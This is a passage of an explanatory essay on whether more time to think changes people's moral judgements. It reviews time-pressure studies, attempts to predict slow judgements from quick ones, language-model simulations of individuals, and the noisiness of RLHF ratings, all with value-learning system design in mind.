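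Tinghög and colleagues' 35-second limit covered reading as well as deciding. Suter and Hertwig's students needed 27 or 28 seconds on average to read a dilemma before their eight seconds began, so the hurried groups in the two studies may have had similar time to think. Some of Tinghög and colleagues' participants may not have finished reading and may have answered partly at random. Random answers push an unpopular choice up towards 50%, which could explain the footbridge result. They wouldn't explain the switch dilemma, where time pressure made an already popular answer more popular.

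Tinghög and colleagues also distracted 311 Swedish students, some with a tiring video task and some by having them remember seven-digit numbers as well. Overall, 46% of answers were utilitarian with the distraction and 51% without it, a difference that could again be due to chance. Approval changed reliably in only one dilemma, in which a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. It fell from 80% to 69% under distraction.

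Time pressure does change answers to some other questions. In a separate session, participants imagined drawing a bean from one of two bowls, with a prize for a coloured one. The large bowl had 9 coloured beans in 100 and the small bowl had 1 in 10, so the small bowl offered the better chance. With seven seconds to answer, 34% chose the large bowl, compared with 18% when they had to wait 20 seconds. Unlike the footbridge dilemma, this question has an agreed right answer, which people can find with a little thought.

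The mixed results fit two other accounts of moral judgement at least as well as Greene's. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that intuition produces most moral verdicts and that reasoning mainly justifies them afterwards. On this account, extra time would rarely change a verdict. Gürçay and Baron propose that both answers come to mind at once and compete, and that the outcome depends on the person and the dilemma. Extra time would then not generally favour either answer.

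### What the same person says first and second

Most of these experiments compared different groups of people, so they can't show how many individuals would have changed their minds. If ten people in a hundred switch to the utilitarian answer and ten switch away from it, the totals stay the same even though a fifth of the people changed their verdicts. A simulated evaluator represents one person, so group totals can't show whether extra time would change its verdict.

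In a two-response experiment, each participant answers the same question twice. *The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2018) used this method in four studies. Participants first answered a moral dilemma under a tight deadline while holding a pattern in memory, then answered it again with no time limit. More than 70% of final utilitarian answers came from people who had already given that answer under pressure. Under Greene's theory, most of these people should have started with the deontological answer.

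The remaining cases are real reversals, so extra time does sometimes lead people to override a first reaction, as the theory predicts. The method may miss some reversals, because people may be reluctant to contradict an answer they committed to a minute earlier. But people who give the utilitarian answer seem more often to have started with it than to have reached it by overriding a first reaction.

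People who give the deontological answer also seem to notice the number of lives at stake almost at once. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) had people judge dilemmas while doing a demanding memory task. The rule against harm and the number of lives saved pointed to different answers in some dilemmas and to the same answer in others. Those who followed the rule were less confident when the two conflicted, even with the memory task. They had apparently taken the number of lives into account with little attention to spare.

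Koop (2013), in *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between two answers. Someone who first recoils from pushing the stranger and then overrules that reaction might move towards "no" before turning back. The recorded paths did not show these reversals.

In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepted part of the criticism, writing that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision". He agreed that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one, but maintained that two distinct processes produce the competing answers. His main evidence is how people with damage to particular parts of the brain respond to the dilemmas.

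Slower thinking does not necessarily give better answers. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) objects to treating deliberate thinking as correct by definition. Psychologists came to associate deliberation with right answers partly through puzzles in which a tempting first answer is wrong. In a moral dilemma, though, someone has to argue for the standard that makes one answer better. So even if more time had reliably made people utilitarian, that would not have shown which answer was closer to their reflective values.

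Intuitive and deliberate decisions may come from a single process. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to each make 60 choices between two imaginary stocks. For each choice, participants saw four experts' predictions and how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told about half the participants to decide quickly and spontaneously, and the rest to reflect and take their time.

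Forst and Glöckner then compared several models of how people might have made these choices. One was a simple rule of following the most reliable expert who favours one stock over the other. Another was a network in which experts and stocks support or suppress each other until the network settles on one stock and the evidence for it. The network fitted most people best in both groups, and deliberation didn't lead more people to use step-by-step rules. But the people who deliberated made choices closer to the mathematically best ones, so they seem to have carried out the same process more carefully.

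If Ruth works like this, extra time could strengthen an early preference instead of removing it. In the drift-diffusion model, the strength of her considerations does not depend on which patient is ahead. In the network, the leading answer can strengthen the evidence that supports it. A slight preference for the parent could then make the seven-year wait seem less important the longer she thinks. However, the experiment used stock choices rather than moral ones, and it did not test whether an early preference grows in this way.

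### Sharing money and punishing other players

Researchers have also studied haste in decisions about real money. In an experiment published in 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak put people in groups of four and gave each person $4. Each could contribute some or all of it to a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and split equally among the four. Each person got back only half of their own contribution, but if everyone contributed everything, they would all end with $8. Rand and his colleagues thought that people learn in daily life that cooperation benefits them, so their first impulse would be to contribute, and deliberation would make them more selfish.

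Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among participants who complied, the fast group contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money. This looked like strong evidence that time can weaken a generous first impulse.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, published their plans before repeating the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Among all participants, those told to hurry contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those told to wait (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). Among only the participants who kept to the time limits, those told to hurry appeared to contribute about 10 percentage points more.

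The second comparison is misleading. Two thirds of the hurried group missed the ten-second deadline, while only 7.5% of the group told to wait answered too early. More cooperative people tend to answer faster, so removing the late answers left the hurried group with unusually many cooperative people, with no similar effect in the other group. In the original experiment, too, the gap shrank when everyone was included, to 8.6 points, which chance could explain.

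Counting everyone also has a drawback, because so many people were late that the comparison tests an instruction to hurry more than it tests hurrying. Still, it gives no reason to think that a short limit makes people more generous. Tinghög and colleagues found a similar result with a simpler choice between keeping a sum of money and giving it to a charity. In their study, 44% of choices were generous under a seven-second limit and 46% after a delay.

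Anyone who collects quick judgements to train a system faces the same problem. If they discard Ruth's late answers, the rest will come disproportionately from cases she finds easy, and the system will learn little about how she handles hard ones. With many human evaluators, discarding late answers would also give more influence to people who decide quickly.

Time seems more likely to affect punishment. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), Philippsen and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Afterwards, players could pay to punish their partners. Under time pressure, cooperative players punished betrayal less often, and players in general became more likely to punish regardless of what their partner had done. Players who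 had betrayed their partners did not change how often they punished betrayal.

In the drift-diffusion model, haste seems to have shifted the starting point towards punishing and weakened the influence of the partner's behaviour. With more time, people punished more purposefully. A system trained on the hurried decisions would learn that these people care less about who deserves punishment than their slower decisions suggest, even though the extra time didn't reverse their values.

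### Time to hear an argument

The dilemmas and games gave participants all the relevant facts at the start, so extra time could do little except make their answers more stable or weaken an initial leaning. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) comes closer to testing how people respond to a new consideration. Participants were asked about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, which most people condemn at once and continue to condemn even when they can't say why. They read either a strong or a weak argument defending the pair, and some had extra time to think about it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had the extra time.

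This suggests that a few minutes can determine whether someone judges an argument on its merits. That matters for designs in which copies of a person send each other reasons, because a copy who has to answer immediately may treat good and bad arguments alike. But extra time also gives a copy more opportunity to absorb a corrupting input, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Paxton and colleagues also tried to make people more reflective. Before judging moral dilemmas, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of sums with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Taking the test first made people more utilitarian, and those who did better on it gave more utilitarian answers. The sums may have made people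 reflect on the dilemmas, but they might also have made people think in terms of numbers, which would favour the option that saves more lives.

A different way of encouraging reflection had a different effect. In three experiments described in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more responsive to whether an action would break a moral rule, compared with relying on intuition. It made them more responsive to the consequences in only one of the three experiments, according to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*.

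The people who thought about reasons sometimes took slightly longer, but the extra time did not consistently account for the effect. How they used the time seems to have mattered more. Telling a simulated evaluator to write down its reasons first, for example, might therefore change its verdicts more than doubling the time limit would. It might also make them worse, since some experiments suggest that explaining a preference can lead people to poorer choices.

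### How often time reverses a verdict

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas, with 14,003 participants. The experimenters had used time limits, distraction, fatigue or instructions to try to encourage or prevent deliberation. Deliberation made answers slightly more utilitarian, with a pooled effect of *g* = 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), where *g* is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. On a dilemma that splits people evenly, a shift of 0.06 would change the answers of only two or three people in a hundred, and a shift of 0.12 would change about five.

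The true average may be smaller still, because small studies that contradicted Greene's theory seem to have been less likely to be published. Houston (2010), *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks...*, is an example of the kind of work that can go unpublished. It is a master's thesis reporting four online experiments with a total of 686 people, by Rehren's count. When Rehren adjusted for the missing results, one method gave an effect of −0.02 and another gave −0.11, although the second tends to overcorrect.

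There are some signs of a real effect in particular settings. The effect was 0.11 in studies that confirmed their attempt to change people's thinking had worked, 0.15 in student samples, and also 0.15 in European samples. Suter and Hertwig's participants were European students, so their large effect may partly reflect who took part. But the average effect was only 0.05 in dilemmas that involve direct bodily harm and divide opinion, where the theory's effect should have been clearest.

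These figures measure the net movement of a group, so more individuals may have changed their minds than the figures show. Most of the variation in results came from differences within studies, not between them. That would make sense if the effect of time depends on the question, and Tinghög and colleagues' results on four dilemmas also suggest that it does. Other researchers have found that the effect depends on whether killing one person would save five or 500. A designer could not apply a single reversal rate to every kind of judgement.

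A few extra minutes usually don't change the typical verdict on sacrificial dilemmas or simple choices about sharing. Reversals are most likely when a strong first reaction opposes considerations the person also accepts, as in Suter and Hertwig's three dilemmas. They should also be common when a person finds the options almost equal, but those changes will go in both directions and mostly reflect noise. When a question involves a hidden fact or an unfamiliar argument, the answer depends largely on something the person has not yet considered. Ruth's kidney case became this kind of question once she read about dialysis.

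The time-pressure experiments described here all gave people far less time than Ruth's hour or year. They test whether people judge differently in the second half-minute than in the first, and provide little evidence about whether months of thought would change the standard a person applies. A low rate of reversal in a laboratory therefore can't justify a one-hour limit, and a high rate wouldn't show that longer deliberation causes values to drift.

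A designer could at least record when people change their minds. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026), in *Complex for Whom?*, did this for economic choices by paying people according to the option they had selected at a randomly chosen second. This gave people a reason to keep their current favourite selected, and the study recorded every change. It also asked how confident each person was at the end. Some people who decided quickly were confident and others were not, perhaps because they found the problem too hard or did not care to engage with it. If Ruth chose the younger patient in 20 seconds, her answer might mean something quite different if she was sure of it than if she had given up.

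## Predicting a person's slow judgement from quick ones

A hospital can't wait a year for Ruth's considered view each time a kidney becomes available. It could ask her hundreds of 20-second questions and a few that she thinks about for much longer, then train a program to predict her slow answers from her quick ones. If this worked, designers could collect judgements in seconds and still design a system around what she would say after months of thought. Iterated distillation and amplification needs something similar. Ought, an organisation that worked with Evans on the problem, notes that in the early rounds, when the person has little help, the distillation step is much like predicting slow judgements.

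Evans and colleagues write a judgement as

*h*(*q*, *u*, *t*)

where *q* is the question, *u* is the person and *t* is the time allowed, which can be fast, medium or slow. The value of *h* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the person gives to some statement. A program learns from judgements at all three speeds, but its score depends only on slow judgements it has not seen. If *ĥ* is its estimate, its error is the average over those judgements of

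[*h*(*q*, *u*, slow) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, slow)]²

If Ruth ends at 0.9 and the program estimated 0.6, her case contributes a squared error of 0.09. The target is her own slow answer, so a good program predicts her mistake if she researches a claim and ends up confidently wrong.

When a slow answer is missing, the program can predict it from the same person's fast answer or from other people's answers to the question. Film recommendation services use other people's ratings in the same way, a method called collaborative filtering. The fast answer helps only if thinking moves people steadily toward their final answer, as Evans and colleagues assume it usually does. Ruth is an exception, because she chose the younger patient, then the older, then the younger again.

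The researchers designed two tasks. In the estimation task, people judge without looking anything up whether one quantity is smaller than another, for example whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is under 371 miles. In the political task, they can use a search engine to judge whether a statement by an American politician or journalist is true. In both tasks, a first guess is somewhat informative and more work usually improves it. Unlike the kidney case, both tasks have answers that the experimenters can check.

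### The 2017 pilot

Evans first tried the tasks on paid online workers, with 250 people and 500 questions per task. Each person answered the same question four times, after 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds for estimation and after 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds for political claims.

Average accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest answers to 79% for the slowest on estimation, and from 56% to 65% on political claims. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 51% and 52% of the time, respectively. Most people used much less time than they had. On political claims, even the most accurate fifth stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

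After several minutes with a search engine, people were right more often, but their confidence grew faster than their accuracy and they became overconfident. On estimation, they went from mostly answering 50% to mostly answering 0% or 100%. Squared error penalises confident mistakes heavily, and by that measure they tended to improve on estimation but get worse on political claims.

Evans counted a change of mind whenever someone moved from one side of 50% to the other between one period and the next. The rates for successive periods were 13%, 13% and 6% on estimation, and 12%, 11% and 5% on political claims. Moving from exactly 50% to one side did not count. Since many people started at 50%, much of the gain in accuracy may have come from people forming a view rather than reversing one. Ruth's case is different because she had a view from the start.

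The pilot also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of human work, and Evans concluded that including some time for research and calculation helped the programs. But the programs predicted the correct answer or the professional fact-checkers' verdict, which served as a very slow judgement by somebody else. The pilot therefore did not test whether a person's quick answers predict the same person's slow ones.

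### The 2018 results

For the main study, Evans and colleagues recruited volunteers from social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities, because paid workers had been hard to motivate without tempting them to look up the answers. In the estimation task, each volunteer had 15 seconds to give a fast answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A "slow" judgement therefore took at most four and a quarter minutes for estimation and eight minutes for political claims.

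The dataset contains roughly 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. To imitate a project that could collect only a few slow judgements, the researchers also trained the programs with most of the slow judgements hidden. In the most severe version, they left the slow judgement visible for only 3% of person-question pairs. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is better.

| Method | Estimation, slow answers kept | Estimation, most hidden | Political, slow answers kept | Political, most hidden |
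|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Copy people who answer similarly | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Find shared patterns across people and questions | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network for collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Pool everyone's answers and fit a trend over time | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Assume the person reaches the truth with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
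| Know the truth and people's average response to it | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Compared with always guessing 50%, the best program reduced squared error by 29% on estimation (0.098 against 0.138) and by 10% on political claims (0.123 against 0.137). Its typical miss, the square root of that error, was about 31 percentage points on estimation and 35 on political claims, compared with 37 for that baseline. When most slow answers were hidden, the best reductions fell to 19% and 7%.

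Assuming that everyone would reach the truth gave by far the worst predictions. After a few minutes of thought, people were still far from certain and sometimes leaned towards the wrong answer. An AI system that knows the right answer therefore can't predict a person's judgement well unless it also knows how that judgement is likely to differ from that answer.

The most successful program overall did not use any information about who was answering. It would have predicted the same answer for Ruth as for anyone else, which makes it unsuitable for a system meant to follow her values.

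For each slow judgement in the test, the researchers removed that person's medium answer to the same question from the training data, and in 80% of cases they removed the fast answer too, so the programs mostly had to work from other people's answers. We can therefore learn little from their errors about how well Ruth's 20-second answer would predict her later one if a program could always see it.

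### Why the dataset was a poor test

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of methods for predicting slow judgements. Fast and slow judgements were so similar that there was little change to predict. The typical volunteer answered only about five questions per task, too few to separate lasting differences between people from noise, and the best two thirds of volunteers may not have differed in skill at all. The programs also couldn't learn which kinds of question people find hard, because each task had fewer than 2,500 questions.

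Among other remedies, they suggested asking about preferences. They tried this once, asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper would be for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Evans had already cited preferences to justify predicting judgements instead of truth, since the slow judgements that ultimately matter for alignment have no objectively correct answer.

That makes it risky to apply even the encouraging results to values. On factual questions, people who don't know the answer often realise it and say 50%, and confident quick judgements were less likely to change. A program could learn to rely on confident first answers and ask people to spend longer on the rest. But Ruth could be quite sure of her first answer and still change it after reading about dialysis, because she couldn't tell from the question that she was missing a fact. The program would rely on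 her first answer even though she needed more time.

On factual questions, different people are also working towards the same answer. For political claims, predictions based on the truth and people's average response to it had a lower error than those of any of the ordinary programs, so a system could improve its predictions just by learning more about the world. In the kidney case, two well-informed people might reach opposite conclusions and both keep them. A program would have to learn what distinguishes them, which is what the 2018 methods did worst at.

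The best program also assumed that judgements change in a straight line over time. Given Ruth's move towards the older patient during her first hour, it would predict a further move in that direction, so it would miss her return to the younger patient after a year.

### Language models as simulated individuals

Unlike the 2018 programs, large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can use the meaning of the question and what a person has said about their own life.

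*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a large attempt to simulate particular people this way, using the model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their political views. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. The researchers then gave the model different amounts of this material and asked it to answer held-out questions as each person would.

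On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, simulations given only a person's demographic details matched 60.4% of that person's answers. Always choosing the most popular answer would have matched 59.3%. Simulations given the interview and the other survey answers matched 72.8%. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the fullest simulations closed about two thirds of the gap between that rate and the 59.3% from always choosing the most popular answer.

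The extra material did not improve predictions in the money games, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a contribution game. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fullest simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the group's average for everyone (0.28). Compared with people, the simulations made choices closer to those that earn the most money. The experiments on haste and sharing don't support the idea that participants would choose this way after careful thought, though they tested delays of only seconds.

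Other studies have found simulated individuals to be less accurate. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models given rich personal information about real people produced answers that correlated only weakly with those people's own (an average *r* of 0.20). These answers were modestly more accurate than those the same model gave without the information. The two studies used different models and measures, so comparing their figures directly would be misleading.

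*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) describes a more relevant test for a system that has to decide about kidneys. It uses data from 132 people who each made 40 choices between two patients, knowing only the patients' ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependants. Eight language models were given 20 of a person's choices and had to predict the other 20 as if they were that person. They were right between 51% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most did about as well, or better, without the 20 examples. GPT-4o's accuracy, for instance, fell from 61% to 57% with them.

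The examples did contain enough information, since a decision tree (a simple set of branching rules) reached 77% after fitting the same 20 choices, and a small neural network reached 82%. The language models interpreted the words correctly but failed to infer how much weight each person gave to each fact. These models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Training on 30 choices from each of the 132 people raised Qwen-3-14B's accuracy on their remaining choices from 58% to 77%.

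Even a perfect score in these studies would not show that a model could predict slow judgements, because the models were predicting how people answered surveys and kidney questions without long deliberation. A simulation that matched all of Ruth's survey answers might still fail to predict what she would think after a month on a transplant ward.

### Does reasoning change a model's own verdict?

Many current models can either answer at once or write out a chain of reasoning first. These two modes seem similar to quick and slow judgement, so a model told to think at length as Ruth might arrive at Ruth's considered view. Researchers can easily check part of this by comparing one model's verdicts in both modes.

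In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current dilemmas such as predictive policing. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. Each model also chose the ethical theory behind its verdict from six labels. The amount of reasoning is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

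| Model | Verdicts that changed | Theory labels that changed | Average reasoning per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 tokens |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 tokens |

Reasoning changed few verdicts, and some of those changes were probably noise, since even within a single mode a model's verdict varied across three attempts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The theory labels changed more often than the verdicts in every model. When a model reasons first, it seems more likely to justify the same verdict differently than to reach a new one, although the labels are only the models' own descriptions.

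Reasoning had more effect on difficult questions than these averages suggest. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios when they answered immediately. On the other 21, which included the footbridge dilemma and torture to stop a bomb, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with reasoning, though this could be chance given how many comparisons Madur made. After reasoning, the models no longer all agreed on four of the 79 easier scenarios.

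Madur used light reasoning settings, and 33 tokens is only a sentence or two, so the experiment can't show what hours of model reasoning would do. The amount of reasoning also doesn't explain the differences between models, since Gemini wrote about six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts.

Reasoning may make a model's answers firmer without moving them towards a particular moral view. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that reasoning models give more utilitarian answers. On the original wording of a trolley problem, the non-reasoning model GPT-4o often wavered or refused to answer. On two reworded versions, it chose to save the greater number nearly every time, as the reasoning models did under every wording.

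This firmness is a drawback when the person being simulated is torn. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as a third option, people used it across most of the kidney scenarios, while the language models rarely did. After training on human choices, the models flipped the coin more often, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. If Ruth's slow judgement was that the patients had equal claims, such a system would probably still pick one.

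Discussion doesn't shift every model's judgements in the same direction either. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models' moral judgements alone and in groups. In dilemmas about failing to act, discussion made Qwen3.5 more favourable to the utilitarian option but made Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 less favourable. If a designer built a tree of simulated Ruths and had them confer, the way their view shifted could depend on which company's model was used to simulate her.

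### Does reasoning help a model predict people?

Madur's models answered for themselves, so those results don't show whether reasoning helps a model imitate somebody else. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested this at the level of groups. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys, and asked 45 models to predict what share of a group would choose each option. In its basic form the score is

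*S* = 100 × (1 − *d*(*P*, *Q*) / *d*(*P*, *U*))

where *P* is the real distribution of answers, *Q* is the model's prediction, *U* gives every option an equal share, and *d* measures how far apart two distributions are. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a model that predicts 60% and 40% has covered half the distance from an even split and scores 50.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80, when it answered without reasoning, and scored 39.46 with a budget of 4,000 reasoning tokens. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step also lowered its score, from 34.55 to 33.11, but more reasoning raised o4-mini's score from 27.77 to 28.99. Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to match people who often answer by rules of thumb.

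Later studies report similar results. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found no improvement from extended reasoning in GPT-5. *OmniSimulator* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on predicting users' decisions from long records of their past behaviour. Reasoning gave little or no consistent gain and sometimes made the predictions worse. The models often wrote generic justifications or shallow guesses instead of working out the particular user's state of mind.

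The human answers in these tests were mostly quick, so reasoning models may still predict slow judgements well. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 would change their answer to a question after a month of thought. A simulator that predicted everyone's later answer perfectly would match only 90% of the quick answers, while one that copied first reactions would match them all. A small loss of accuracy on quick answers could therefore mean either that a model predicts reflective values well or that it replaces people's views with its own.

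### Whose slow judgement is it?

Some of the evidence supports the less welcome explanation, that a model asked to simulate Ruth's year might reach her conclusion because it favours years of life whoever it is simulating. Dickerson and colleagues found that, in kidney cases that divide people, models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to time on the waiting list. Ruth's judgement after her year also rested on years of life. If another woman's reflection had led her to put waiting time first, the same model might attribute Ruth's answer to her.

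Models also have trouble producing the reasons a particular person would give. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) used people's written reasons to predict whether they would buy a product. One person, for example, doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect them well enough. People's real reasons gave the best predictions, and reasons a language model invented for them often made the predictions worse. Shopping is very different from organ allocation, but a simulated deliberation about kidneys would also consist of reasons the model attributes to Ruth.

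The quality of those reasons matters because they can determine the verdict. In 30 moral cases, *MoReBench* (2025) replaced three models' reasoning with arguments written by human experts. The models' choices could change when the new argument favoured the opposite action. A model given Ruth's real arguments might therefore reach her conclusion, but a mistaken guess about them could lead it to the wrong answer.

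Researchers can test simulated reflection more directly by comparing it with the views of people who have had time to deliberate. In a deliberative poll, a representative group answers questions, studies balanced information, discusses the issues, and then answers again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Average opinions often shift substantially, and the two sides move closer together on some polarised policy questions.

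A model can give realistic answers before deliberation and still shift in the opposite direction from real people afterward. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) had models play supporters of American political parties and measured their views before and after they read balanced arguments. Real participants in such polls become less hostile to the opposing party, but GPT-5.1's simulated partisans became more hostile, which a test of only their opening opinions would not have shown.

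Even if a simulated change of mind goes in the right direction, it is useful to a designer who wants Ruth's reflective values only if it comes from considerations that would have moved her. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated discussions with a real deliberative poll and found that a simulation can look like deliberation without its participants changing their minds because of what others say.

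Deliberative polls measure groups, so they can't show whether a model follows one person's thinking. Researchers could adapt a check from Park and colleagues' study, which compared each simulation with the real person and with a generic simulation given no personal information. Simulations given only demographic details agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. With the interview and surveys, agreement was 64% with the generic simulation and 73% with the person, so these simulations resembled the person more than the model's default.

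To do the same for slow judgements, researchers would need people to answer a set of moral questions, deliberate for weeks and answer again. They could then take the questions on which Ruth changed her mind and compare the reasoning simulation's verdicts with her later answers and with the verdicts the model reaches when it reasons for itself. If the simulation matched the model's verdicts more often than Ruth's later answers, longer reasoning would be producing the model's slow judgement instead of hers.

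## How stable quick ratings are and what optimising them does

If Ruth answered a set of kidney questions, thought about them for weeks and answered again, some of her answers would change even if she had learned nothing in between. Researchers need to know how much answers vary without reflection before they can attribute a change to it. This variation matters to designers too, because a system that searches for the options with the highest quick ratings will tend to choose ones that people have overrated.

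### Asking the same question again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues measured this variation by inviting each participant to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each comparison gave eight facts about each patient. Six of the 60 comparisons came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

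The easiest repeated comparisons had seven facts favouring one patient and one favouring the other, while the hardest had four favouring each. Participants departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when more of the facts conflicted. If each answer has a 20% chance of departing from the usual one, two answers to the same question will disagree about a third of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32).

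To separate noise from real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, giving each fact a weight. They then checked how often a person's models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons. If Ruth's models from Monday and Friday agree, she probably used the same standard on both days, even if a few of her answers flipped. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12).

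The researchers then divided people by whether their answers and their models were steadier than the median. Both were steady for 147 people and unsteady for 153. Another 49 had steady answers but unsteady models. The remaining 55 had unsteady answers but steady models, the pattern that looks most like noise around a fixed standard.

A change in someone's fitted model between sessions is weaker evidence that their values changed than it seems. Each model is fitted to 60 answers, and if many of them are noisy, the weights will differ between sessions even for someone whose values stayed the same. People who answered less consistently also tended to have less stable models (a rank correlation of 0.65). Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

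People had the same 20 seconds or so for their later answers and no new information, so those answers were not necessarily more considered than the earlier ones, although practice may have helped some people work out what they cared about. The instability still affects any system that learns from such choices. Programs trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than for the 147 who were steady on both.

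The ratings that train chatbots vary too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these ratings don't express a preference.

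In two public datasets, some people rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot conversations, 136 of 683 pairs of these repeat ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of the cases in which someone rated identical text inconsistently. They attributed 25 to people who had no opinion but had to give a number, and 14 to people who had made up a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. They thought only one case reflected a real but unsettled view. The researchers inferred these explanations from the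 content and the scores, without asking the raters.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system are. When the same person rated two requests that differed only in wording, the scores were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering raters by consistency flipped the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The filter was crude, splitting the raters at the median consistency and repeatedly drawing panels of five from each half. Panels from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and panels from the less consistent half flipped 11.

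In this analysis, raters counted as "inconsistent" if their scores varied nearly as much within one topic as across random requests. A careful rater who distinguished mild requests from dangerous ones on the same topic could therefore count as inconsistent. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the choice of raters clearly affects the verdicts. It is less clear whether filtering out inconsistent raters brings the verdicts closer to anyone's reflective values.

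Nothing suggests that the second ratings in either dataset were more reflective than the first. In PRISM they differed only in being given later, and in PluriHarms the important difference was the wording.

### Ratings after days or weeks

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who had a chance to learn something between ratings. For two weeks, the participants used a browser extension that asked them to rate a chatbot's answers straight after a conversation, then again when an email on a similar subject suggested that they might have acted on the advice.

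The participants rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. The average change was −0.38 on a five-point scale (*p* = 0.045). Ratings of relevance, accuracy, clarity and harmfulness also became less favourable on average, but chance could explain each of those changes. The result for trust is also weak evidence, because the study tested five qualities with only eight people.

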